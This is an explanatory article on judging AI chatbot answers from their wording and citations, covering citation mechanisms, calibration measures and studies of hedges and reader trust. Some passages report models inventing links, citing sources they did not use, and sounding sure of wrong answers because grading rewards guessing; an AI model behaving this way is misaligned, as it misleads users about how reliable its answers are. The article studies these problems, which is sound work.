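# Judging an AI answer's reliability from its wording and its sources

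## What a reader of an AI answer can see

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer factual questions using a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece from patterns it learned in a very large body of writing. Many can also search the web while they work on an answer. Their prose can be just as fluent when the facts in it are wrong, so someone deciding whether to believe an answer has to go by what is on the screen: the wording, any links, and in some products an activity record, which is the product's own display of the searches it ran and the pages it opened.

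Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The exchange is invented, though the date is real. The answer might come back in any of these forms:

- "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in March 1932."
- "I believe the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, but I'm not certain."
- "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in March 1932", followed by a link to a page on the bridge's history.

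All of the answers are correct, but a reader who needed to ask cannot know that. The flat statement gives the reader only the claim, and it would look the same whether the date appeared thousands of times in the training text or was a lucky guess. The hedged version adds an uncertainty marker, a word or phrase that signals confidence or doubt. The marker may carry some information about the model's chance of being right, or it may be a habit of phrasing, and the reader cannot tell which from one answer. The version with the link lets the reader open the page and look for the date. Until the reader does that, the link does not show that the page supports the date.

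### Where a claim comes from

The date in those answers could have three origins. The model may have recalled it from training. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what text it produces, but they do not include a list of the documents behind each fact. A recalled claim can therefore be accurate without being traceable to a particular page.

The date may instead come from pages retrieved for this question. The product runs a search and gives the model text from the results, along with the question, before it writes the answer. Or the claim may come from another tool, such as a calculator, a database or a live feed. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says in its developer documentation that its web search tool can draw on sports, weather and finance feeds, which appear under their own labels in the list of sources. A football score from such a feed may have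 no article for the reader to open.

A document that the user pastes into the conversation works much like a retrieved page, except that the reader already has the source. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of methods for tying AI text to evidence, treats this case as a separate category.

Even if readers know that an AI product can search the web, they can't be sure where a given claim came from. In OpenAI's standard set-up, the model may search or not, depending on the question. Google says its Gemini models work the same way, searching only if the model's analysis of the question suggests that a search would help. One sentence can also combine information from different origins. If a chatbot writes that a bridge opened in 1932 and is therefore 94 years old, the year might come from a web page and the age from the model's own subtraction,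 but the sentence states both in the same tone.

### How a citation gets into an answer

A citation and the claim beside it may have different origins. A model can write a citation from memory, producing a web address or book title the same way it produces any other words. Nothing in that process checks whether the address exists, so the model may invent a link that never led to a page.

A model can also write a citation using search results it has been given. In the process OpenAI describes in its guide for developers, the software gives each retrieved item a short identifier. The model copies the identifier into its answer where the citation belongs, between special marker characters that the reader never sees. The software then finds the marker, looks up the identifier and can put a link in the marker's place. The address therefore comes from the search results and not from the model's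 memory, which removes one source of error. The model can still copy the identifier of the wrong item or write one that matches nothing. OpenAI's sample instructions forbid the model to invent identifiers, and OpenAI also advises developers to validate citations before the user sees them.

In the remaining method, software attaches the citation by linking a span of text to a retrieved document. Google's developer interface returns the answer as plain text with a separate block of data. That block lists the retrieved pages and gives the starting and ending characters of passages in the answer, pairing each passage with one or more of those pages. A few lines of the developer's code then insert numbered links into the text. In Google's sample answer about the 2024 European football championship, the sentence naming the winner links to one page, and the sentence about the record number of titles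 links to two.

Real products combine these methods. Cohere sells language models to businesses, and its documentation page *RAG Citations* describes two modes that developers can choose between. In the default mode, the model finishes its answer and then supplies citations for particular spans of text. In the faster mode, it produces citations as it writes, with some loss of precision. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature of the Claude models in which the model writes citations in a fixed format and software converts them into a quoted passage and a location, such as a page range in a PDF. Because the software extracts the quotation from the document itself, Anthropic can call these citations "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This guarantee is useful, but it covers only the existence of the passage, not whether the passage supports the sentence or whether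 the document is correct.

Schreieder and colleagues distinguish systems that retrieve pages before writing from systems that write first and then look for supporting pages. In the second kind, the cited page cannot have informed the answer. Even when retrieval comes first, a model may reach its answer without using the source and cite it anyway. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*.

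All of these processes can produce the same small number or underlined word on the screen, so a reader usually cannot tell from its appearance which one produced it.

### Reliability and checkability

The reliability of an AI answer is easy to confuse with its checkability. Reliability is how likely a claim in the answer is to be true. Checkability is whether a reader can test the claim against a source they can open, even if the claim turns out to be false.

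The answer states flatly that the bridge opened in March 1932, which is true, but it gives no source. The reader must either believe the claim blindly or verify it alone, which *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes as the default position of anyone using a language model.

Now suppose the chatbot answers that the bridge opened in 1930 and links to a genuine page about its construction. The page mentions 1930 because the two halves of the arch met in August of that year, but the bridge did not open then. A reader can find the mistake in about a minute by opening the page and reading the sentence around the date. Someone who sees the link but doesn't open it will come away with the wrong year, and may trust it more than if the chatbot had given no source.

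In a worse case, the linked page itself gives the wrong opening date, 1930. A reader who properly checks the claim against the page will find that they agree and still be misled. As Menick and colleagues write, "not all claims supported by evidence are true".

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) define a claim as attributable to a source if an ordinary listener would agree to "According to this source, ..." with the claim filled in. "According to this page, the bridge opened in 1930" passes this test if the page gives that date, even though the bridge opened in 1932. The researchers deliberately exclude whether the claim is factual from their definition and leave the quality of the source to other measures. It seems right for a reader to separate these questions too, since comparing a claim with a page and deciding whether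 to trust the page take different kinds of knowledge.

### Calibration and discrimination

A reader's sense of how likely an answer is to be right can be good in two different ways, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right: among all the answers that get confidence *p*, a share *p* should be correct (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026, *CALIBER*). Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

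Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and a reader gives each one an 80% chance of being right. The reader is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which 20 answers are wrong. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more. Here all the answers fall into one group, where confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the error is zero. Finlay and colleagues warn that a low calibration error can mislead in this way, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point with a model that always reports its average accuracy.

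The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The 100 answers contain 1,600 such pairs (80 times 20), and this reader gives both answers in every pair the same confidence, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

A second reader gives 90% to each of the 80 right answers and 60% to each of the 20 wrong ones. This reader is badly calibrated, with ratings 10 points too low for the right answers and 60 points too high for the wrong ones, for an expected calibration error of 20 points. But the reader's discrimination is perfect, with an AUC of 1.

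The difference matters most to someone with limited time. If both readers can check only 20 answers, the second checks the 20 with low scores and catches every error, while the first has to choose at random and will catch about four. The second reader also has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.16 (lower is better). This score averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, so it reflects both qualities.

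The same measures apply to the model. Its internal confidence is an estimate of the probability it assigns to its answer being right, based on its output probabilities or on repeated samples. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probability the model gives to each letter. On a short factual question, the researcher can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true". A researcher without access to the probabilities can ask the question many times and count how often the answer stays the same. These estimates are imperfect. Output probabilities apply to pieces of text, so a model may split its probability between "March 1932" and "19 March 1932" although both give the same date. A model that has learned a wrong date may also repeat it with high confidence every time.

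Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that products do not usually show users the probability a model assigns to its answer. Readers have only the language to go on. In the paper's made-up example, the model gives its chosen answer a probability of 46%, a reader who sees only the accompanying explanation puts it at 95%, and the answer is wrong. A percentage in the text does not solve this by itself. The model writes "I'm 90% sure" the same way it writes the rest of the answer, so the figure may not match its internal confidence.

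### The source trail

When an answer has a citation, the reader can follow a source trail from a claim to the lookup, the page and the passage that should support it. A lookup is a search, page visit or other tool call that the product makes while preparing the answer. Any of the four parts of the trail can fail even when the other three are sound.

1. **Claim.** The reader has to know which statement the citation covers. One of OpenAI's sample instructions puts citations at the end of a paragraph unless the paragraph is long, so a single link may follow four or five statements. When developers switch off inline citations in the models of xAI, the maker of Grok, the answer may come with a list of pages met during the search and no indication of which page goes with which sentence. The statement also has to be complete enough to test. Rashkin and colleagues use the example of "he was 25 years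 old", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is and when.
2. **Lookup.** Something has to have been looked up. OpenAI's web search records searching, opening a page and finding text within a page as separate actions, so a record can show a search without showing that the model opened any result. The tool also keeps a full list of the addresses it consulted, which is often longer than the list it cites.
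3. **Page.** The address has to lead to a page, and ideally to the same text the model had. That can fail even for a real page. OpenAI lets developers restrict the tool to cached or indexed copies, and the live page may have changed since.
4. **Passage.** Somewhere on the page there have to be words that bear out the claim. A link to a whole document leaves the reader to find them. OpenAI's guide compares citing an entire employee handbook with citing the one paragraph that contains the rule.

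For the bridge, a model might write from memory the address of a real history page that gives the date as March 1932. Although the model didn't look anything up, a reader can open the page and confirm the date. In another answer, the model might search, open a good page and report the date correctly, but the page might be gone when the reader checks a year later. The activity record would show a proper lookup, but the reader would have nothing to compare the claim with.

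## What hedges and confident phrases say about accuracy

A hedge such as "probably" helps the reader of an AI answer only if answers containing it are right less often than answers that sound sure. Researchers can test this by asking a model many questions with known answers, grouping the replies by the phrase each one contains, and calculating the share of each group that is right. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, call this accuracy rate the phrase's "marker confidence". "Probably" might have a marker confidence of 95% in one model and 40% in another.

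Suppose a model answers 200 history questions and 200 law questions, and each answer contains exactly one of three phrases. The figures are invented.

| Phrase | History answers right | Marker confidence, history | Law answers right | Marker confidence, law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "certainly" | 90 of 100 | 90% | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| "probably" | 42 of 60 | 70% | 39 of 60 | 65% |
| "I'm not sure" | 16 of 40 | 40% | 14 of 40 | 35% |

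On history questions, the model's phrases match its accuracy well, and a reader with little time could check the "I'm not sure" answers first. On legal questions, the accuracy of "certainly" answers is 30 points lower than in history and slightly below that of "probably" answers. A reader who learned from history questions how much to trust this model's "certainly" would trust its legal answers far too much.

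Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on that mistake. The formula, as Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) give it in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, is:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

The sum runs over groups of answers. Group m has nₘ answers, accₘ is the share of them that are right, and confₘ is their average confidence. The total number of answers is n. Here, each phrase forms a group. If the reader applies the history figures to law, the error is (100/200 × 30) + (60/200 × 5) + (40/200 × 5), or 17.5 points. The error would be zero on new history questions with the same accuracy rates.

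Most papers call the previous section's AUC the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Here it measures how well phrases separate right answers from wrong ones. The invented model scores 0.75 in history and 0.57 in law, the latter not far above chance. The score depends on how the phrases rank by confidence, not on the probability each one implies. A model could use "probably" in a way no English speaker would and still score well, as long as its "certainly" answers were right more often than its "probably" answers.

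### When the subject changes

Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether models use hedges and confident phrases consistently, regardless of what the phrases mean to people. They tested seven models on seven datasets of questions, whose subjects included school mathematics, common sense, medicine and law. For each model, they measured the accuracy of answers containing each phrase on one part of a dataset, then used those figures to predict accuracy on another part of the same dataset or on a different dataset.

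The average calibration error for phrases was 8.2 points within a dataset and 17.7 across datasets. When the researchers asked the models for a percentage instead, the error averaged 16.6 points, so phrases were better calibrated than percentages on familiar questions and slightly worse on unfamiliar ones. The comparison somewhat favors the phrases, because the researchers used known answers to work out what probability each phrase stood for but didn't adjust the models' percentages.

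The order of the phrases, from most to least accurate, also varied a lot between datasets. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a model's phrases kept the same order in every dataset, and 0 would mean that the order in one dataset didn't help predict the order in another. The average was 0.21, and the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached only 0.37. Swaps like the one between "certainly" and "probably" in the table are therefore common.

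The researchers also looked for phrases that marked an answer as almost certainly wrong. Only 4 of the 49 pairings of model and dataset had a regularly used phrase with a marker confidence below 10%. That threshold seems strict for multiple-choice questions, where random guessing gets 20% or 25% right. More accurate models used their phrases more consistently across datasets (a correlation of −0.88 between accuracy and variation), though seven models is a small sample. The newest models, GPT-4o and the Qwen2.5 family, date from 2024.

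Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested newer models and compared phrases with the models' internal confidence instead of their accuracy. A model might use "I think" consistently when its internal confidence is middling, even if its accuracy at that level varies from subject to subject. They had the model answer the same question repeatedly and estimated its confidence in the original sentence as the share of answers that did not contradict it. A phrase's marker internal confidence is the average over all sentences containing it. If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidence of 90%, 70% and 50%, its marker internal confidence is 70%.

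They ran 13 models on 11 datasets, telling each model to use at most one marker per sentence when it was uncertain. They treated the absence of any hedge as a marker in its own right. Their seven measures, with the lowest and highest results among the models, were:

| What the measure captures | Range across 13 models |
|---|---|
| Error when a phrase's average predicts internal confidence in the same dataset | 8 to 16 points |
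| The same error in a different dataset | 12 to 29 points |
| Variation in one phrase's value from dataset to dataset, relative to its average | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| Variation between different phrases within one dataset, relative to their average | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| Agreement in the ranking of phrases between datasets (1 is identical) | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| Correlation between a phrase's value and the model's accuracy on the dataset | 0.07 to 0.70 |
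| Correlation between a phrase's value and how well the model's wording, as people would read it, matches its internal confidence | −0.66 to 0.68 |

Accuracy varies little between phrases, and this is the variation that matters most to a reader. If a model's phrases averaged 80% accuracy, a variation of 0.2 relative to that average would put the typical phrase within about 16 points of it, so "I'm fairly sure" and "possibly" would not be far apart. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model tested, the variation was 0.08. Within a family, larger models tended to have steadier accuracy for each phrase across datasets, but they did not separate the phrases any better.

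Ranking agreement looks more encouraging, at 0.68 or above for 11 of the 13 models, but much of it comes from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences, agreement fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it barely changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B. This probably explains part of the gap between their rankings and the much weaker ones in the 2025 study, although the two studies also measured different things. For a reader, whether an answer hedges is likely to be more informative than which hedge it uses.

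Liu and Cohan also found that phrases with high internal confidence tended to accompany right answers and phrases with low internal confidence wrong ones, so the wording gives some indication of accuracy. The worst mismatches involved the most confident phrases, which models seemed to use more or less automatically. Doubtful phrases more often accompanied real disagreement among the repeated answers. These findings don't directly test accuracy, since repeated answers can agree on a mistake.

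### "Very likely" to a person and to a model

A model can use a phrase consistently and still mislead someone who reads it as ordinary English. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared what such phrases mean when models use them with what they mean to people. They first compiled average human ratings for 115 phrases from published research in psychology and decision science. People took "likely" to mean a 66% chance, "very likely" about 85% and "almost certain" 92%.

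For the models, the researchers wrote an algorithm that finds the number for each phrase that best predicts whether answers containing it are right. On a set of science exam questions, it gave GPT-4o's "very likely" a value of 36% and its "almost certain" 68%. Some values were close to the ones people give, such as 84% for "sure", compared with 83% from people. But "I think" got 71%, higher than "almost certain", which hardly any English speaker would expect.

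The broad mismatch is more believable than any single figure. The researchers trained the algorithm on 300 questions from each dataset, so it had few examples of the rarer phrases, and it pulls the values of similarly worded phrases towards each other. It gave "likely" a value of exactly zero, which does not mean that GPT-4o is always wrong when it writes "likely". The values are not simple accuracy rates, and they do not show how GPT-4o would define a phrase such as "very likely" if asked.

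Even so, the ordinary meanings of the phrases were of some use. When Duan and colleagues used the human ratings to score the answers of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 (the newest model in the study), the AUROC was clearly above 0.5, the level of chance, in seven of eight pairings of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.41, so trusting its more confident phrases would have been worse than guessing. With values fitted to the model, that score rose to about 0.6. Software can apply fitted values, but a person reading one answer doesn't have them.

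### Self-reported percentages

Asking a model for a percentage avoids the vagueness of words, but the percentage still has to reflect how likely the answer is to be right. The evidence on whether it does seems contradictory at first.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, gave 12 models 1,965 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams (655 originals, each with two rewordings). For each question, the models divided 100% confidence among the four options. GPT-4o averaged 64.4% confidence when it was right and 59.0% when it was wrong. The paper reports this 5.4-point gap as the largest of any model, although its own results show a gap of 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B. Across all 12 models, confidence averaged 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. Weaker models were often more confident.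 For example, Qwen2-7B got 46% of the questions right with confidence of about 75%, and its confidence was slightly higher when it was wrong. The newest model in the study was Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, set chatbots and people the same tasks and found their confidence judgments about equally accurate, with the chatbots sometimes ahead. The AUROCs across the five experiments were:

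| Task | People | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting American football results | 0.52 | ChatGPT-3.5 0.55, Bard 0.60 |
| Predicting Oscar winners | 0.58 | ChatGPT-3.5 0.75, Gemini 1.0 Ultra 0.58 |
| Guessing what a sketch shows | 0.79 | ChatGPT-4 0.76, Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.74 |
| Popular-culture trivia | 0.50 | ChatGPT-4o 0.57, Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.62, Claude Sonnet 3.5 0.65, Claude Haiku 3.5 0.48 |
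| Facts about an unnamed university | 0.52 | ChatGPT-4o 0.54, Gemini Flash 2.0 0.58, Claude Sonnet 3.7 0.52, Claude Haiku 3.5 0.54 |

The newest models here were Gemini Flash 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. People were at or near chance on both trivia tasks, so "as good as people" was a low standard. The results of the two studies may be close. GPT-4o's confidence scores in the medical study varied widely, with standard deviations of 14 to 16 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, a gap of 5.4 points between the averages would give an AUROC of roughly 0.6, which is within the range that Cash and colleagues found for trivia.

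Differences in scoring explain much of the apparent conflict. Omar and colleagues compared confidence in right and wrong answers, which tests discrimination. Cash and colleagues also asked the chatbots how many questions they expected to get right in total, which tests calibration. On the Oscars, Gemini predicted it would get an average of 6.13 of nine categories right, and it averaged exactly that. But its AUROC, which measures discrimination, was only 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

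The type of question also matters. GPT-4o was underconfident in the medical exam, with confidence of 63% and accuracy of 74%. It was overconfident in the popular-culture trivia, where it estimated that it had answered 17.2 of 22 questions correctly but had answered only 13.8 correctly. The medical format may have lowered confidence, since any weight a model gave to other options reduced the weight on its chosen one. The trivia questions had only two possible answers, and the confidence scale for each ran from 50% to 100%.

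Models also differ in how much they overestimate their scores, even on the same task. Gemini 1.5 Flash identified fewer than one of the 20 sketches on average, but afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.4. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 and estimated 16.1. People estimated their scores more accurately after playing the game than before, while both chatbots became less accurate.

Newer models have done better on medical questions. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions and asked for a confidence score in a separate prompt after each answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the six, had a calibration error of 6.0 points, compared with 6.3 for GPT-5 and 12.7 for GPT-4o. The error also varied by specialty, from 4.1 points for questions about skin to 14.1 for social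 and preventive medicine, though with 100 questions per specialty some of that spread will be chance. GPT-5 got 91% of the questions right, so it would have had a low calibration error even if it had given a confidence score of 91 every time.

GPT-5's calibration was much worse on harder questions. Tao and colleagues asked it to state its confidence as a percentage on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong, and found a calibration error of 43 points. The two studies used different prompts, but the harder questions probably explain most of a gap that large. A model whose confidence stays high whatever the question will look well calibrated on an easy test and badly overconfident on a hard one. A reader who sees "95% sure" usually doesn't know whether their question is easy or hard for the model.

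### Why models sound certain

How developers grade models is part of the explanation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Two models might each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first guesses on the other 40 and gets ten right, so it scores 70 but makes 30 false statements. The second responds "I don't know" to the other 40, so it scores 60 and makes no false statements. The first model ranks higher, so a developer who wants a better score has a reason to train models to guess.

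Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, each wrong answer loses three points, so the guessing model would fall to −20 and the model that abstained would keep its 60. The penalty changes when answering improves a model's expected score, but it doesn't directly affect how the model words its answers, because a test that checks only the date gives "certainly 1932" and "possibly 1932" the same mark.

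Developers also collect human raters' choices between pairs of answers and train models to produce the kind that raters prefer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined collections of these choices and found a bias against answers that expressed uncertainty. A rater who doesn't know the true answer can't tell whether a hedge is needed, so training may remove useful hedges along with needless ones.

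The effect is visible when nobody asks a model to hedge. Tao and colleagues put SimpleQA questions to ten models with a plain prompt, then used a small program trained on human ratings of hedged sentences to convert the wording of each answer into a confidence score. GPT-5, the newest model they tested, had a calibration error of 47 points and an AUROC of 0.50, which means its wording was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Six of the other nine models had AUROCs below 0.6.

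### Making the wording informative

A model's default wording may still leave out information the model has about its own reliability. Tao and colleagues repeated the test with an added instruction in the prompt to hedge when uncertain. On SimpleQA, calibration and discrimination improved in all ten models. For Claude Sonnet 4, the calibration error fell from 54 points to 20 and the AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.82. GPT-5 barely changed, with an AUROC of 0.53 and a calibration error still at 47 points.

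The best way to ask also depends on the model. Percentages worked better for GPT-5, with an AUROC of 0.72, but were no better than chance for Claude Sonnet 4, at 0.49. Some instructions don't help. When Liu and Cohan used a prompt telling four models that they had good insight into their own uncertainty, the phrases became less distinct from one another in all four. For Llama-3.1-8B, the variation between phrases fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

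Tao and colleagues also tried training a model to convey its confidence by default, so that users wouldn't need to know the right prompt. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer each training question ten times and used the agreement among the answers to assign one of five confidence levels. They then trained it on sentences that other models had written to express the assigned level. With a plain prompt, the retrained model's AUROC on NQ-Open, a set of general factual questions, rose from 0.50 to 0.73, and its calibration error fell from 44 points to 28. The gains were much smaller on SimpleQA, where the AUROC rose from 0.48 to 0.58 and the calibration error stayed at about 76 points, so the model still sounded sure of many wrong answers.

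Another approach leaves the model alone and edits what it writes. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe such a method in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*. The "retrieval" in the title is of hedging phrases, and the system does not look for evidence about the claim. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers a question 20 times. The system groups the answers by meaning and takes one from the largest group.
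2. It estimates confidence, for example from how many of the 20 answers fall into that group.
3. It corrects the estimate with a formula fitted to earlier questions whose answers are known. If answers with 90% agreement were right only 60% of the time, the formula lowers 90% to about 60%.
4. It finds hedging phrases that match the corrected figure in a prepared list, and a language model rewrites the answer using them.

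An AI could hedge the false claim that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1930 by writing "The bridge may have opened in 1930". The date would still be wrong, but the reader would have some reason to check it.

Yeh and colleagues tested this on five open models, the newest of which was Gemma 4 31B. When they used agreement among answers as the signal, the calibration error of the wording fell by an average of 49.8% on MMLU (exam questions across many academic subjects), 58.7% on SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and 45.0% on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). These reductions are relative to each model's original error.

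They also measured what they call faithfulness, or how little a reader would have to revise their belief on learning the truth. Answers score worst when they are wrong and readers agree that they sound sure. By this measure, the mismatch fell by about 66% on SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA, but by only 22% on MMLU.

The correction in step 3 must be fitted on questions with known answers, but a chatbot gets questions on every subject. When the researchers fitted the formula on one dataset and applied it to another, the calibration error still fell by between 30% and 62%, a better result than the earlier findings on shifting phrases might suggest. The method takes more computation because the system generates 20 answers to deliver one. The "readers" in these measurements were three language models, which rated how confident each sentence sounded. Yeh and colleagues checked these ratings against human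 ratings that Tao and colleagues had collected, but they measured the gains using only the models' ratings of the rewritten answers.

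## How readers respond to wording and to citations

A hedge or a link helps only if it changes what a reader believes or does. Yeh and colleagues used language models in place of readers, but other researchers have tested people. The results with people can look contradictory, partly because researchers use "trust" for several different measurements.

Suppose a chatbot says the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1930 and adds a link. Researchers can measure stated trust by asking readers how much they trust the answer on a scale from 1 to 10. They can measure agreement by asking readers when the bridge opened and counting how many say 1930, and checking by recording who opens the link. The same person can score high on one measure and low on another. A reader might rate the answer 4 and still say 1930 because they have no better idea, or rate it 9 and open the link anyway because they need the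 date for a plaque.

Researchers who measure readers' stated trust or agreement also need to separate right answers from wrong ones to tell whether readers are better off. If a citation makes readers agree more often with every answer, it helps them when the answer is right and harms them when it is wrong.

### What readers infer from default wording

Steyvers and colleagues compared models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. They recruited 301 people in the United States and gave each one 40 questions with a model's answers, most of which included an explanation. For each question, the participant estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o-mini had answered trivia questions. Participants never saw the models' internal confidence, and the researchers told those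 with trivia questions not to look anything up.

Of the 301 participants, 122 read explanations in the model's default style. The other 179 read altered versions, which the researchers used to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Calibration error is in percentage points, and lower is better.

| Model | Measure | Internal confidence | Readers, default wording | Readers, matched wording |
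|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| PaLM 2 | AUC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Calibration error | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | AUC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Readers who saw the models' explanations in their default wording were only slightly better than chance (an AUC of 0.5) at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence distinguished them much better, so the explanations left out useful information.

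Readers also trusted the multiple-choice answers too much. As with models' self-reported percentages, the size of the error depends partly on how hard the questions are. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the full range of the models' internal confidence, so many were hard for the models. GPT-4o-mini got 63% of the experiment's questions right, but 85% of the 5,000 they were chosen from.

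Knowing the subject didn't seem to help. Readers of GPT-3.5's explanations who rated their own expertise in a topic above 50% had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the rest, and the researchers found no good evidence that this difference was real.

All three models date from 2022 to 2024, so the figures for their internal confidence may not hold for current models. The readers' figures depend on the explanations as well as the people, since readers can't detect a difference that isn't in the wording. Newer models' wording is not necessarily more informative. In the test by Tao and colleagues, GPT-5's default wording was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

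### Longer explanations

The finding about length is more likely to hold for newer models because it concerns how people react. Steyvers and colleagues had each model write responses at three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest responses had no explanation, just a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

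Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in the bare sentences. The researchers measured the evidence for these differences with Bayes factors, which show how many times better the data fit a real difference than no difference. The factor was 25 for long explanations against short ones, and over 100 for short explanations against the bare sentences.

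A paragraph of supporting detail made readers more confident in an answer but no better at telling whether it was right. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare sentences, and the Bayes factor favored no difference by about four to one.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Participants then returned to the same questions and tried follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or for sources. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some of the increase may have been justified, since some participants gave checking sources as a reason, but others mentioned only that they had received more information or that ChatGPT had repeated itself. The study was too small to show how common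 this is.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The altered explanations in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues also varied in how sure they sounded. The researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their internal confidence. Readers had the least confidence in "not sure" answers and the most in "sure" ones.

The researchers simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its internal confidence, but no participant actually used one. The simulation kept only the ratings of answers where wording and confidence agreed. For GPT-3.5, these were "not sure" versions of answers with internal confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" versions between 65% and 75%, and "sure" versions above 75%.

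With this selection, the gap between readers' calibration error and the model's shrank from 16.0 points to 4.6 for GPT-3.5, and from 13.7 to 7.1 for PaLM 2. Readers of GPT-4o-mini's answers were better calibrated than the model's internal confidence. The gap in discrimination shrank by about two-thirds for GPT-3.5, a third for PaLM 2 and half for GPT-4o-mini.

These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.65 instead of 0.69, and the calibration error was 20.3 points instead of 15.0. Both are still better than with default wording.

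Some of the doubtful explanations contained more than a hedge. When GPT-3.5 had to express doubt about a correct physics answer, it gave a poor reason for doubting it in one reply and then named a different option as correct. A reader might react to the contradiction as much as to "I am not sure". In another experiment, with 81 people, the models instead rewrote their default explanations to sound either more sure or less sure. The results were similar, with AUCs of 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for PaLM 2.

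Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' judgments about the model but did not make their own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants could tell from a hedge that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to find a better one and had nowhere to look one up.

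### Hedges when readers can look things up

In an earlier experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them consult anything they liked. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. One of these groups saw no hedges, one saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems..." on half of the answers, and one saw impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems..." instead. A fourth group worked without the AI.

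The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. Even so, participants who saw first-person hedges got more questions right than those who saw none. They also had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

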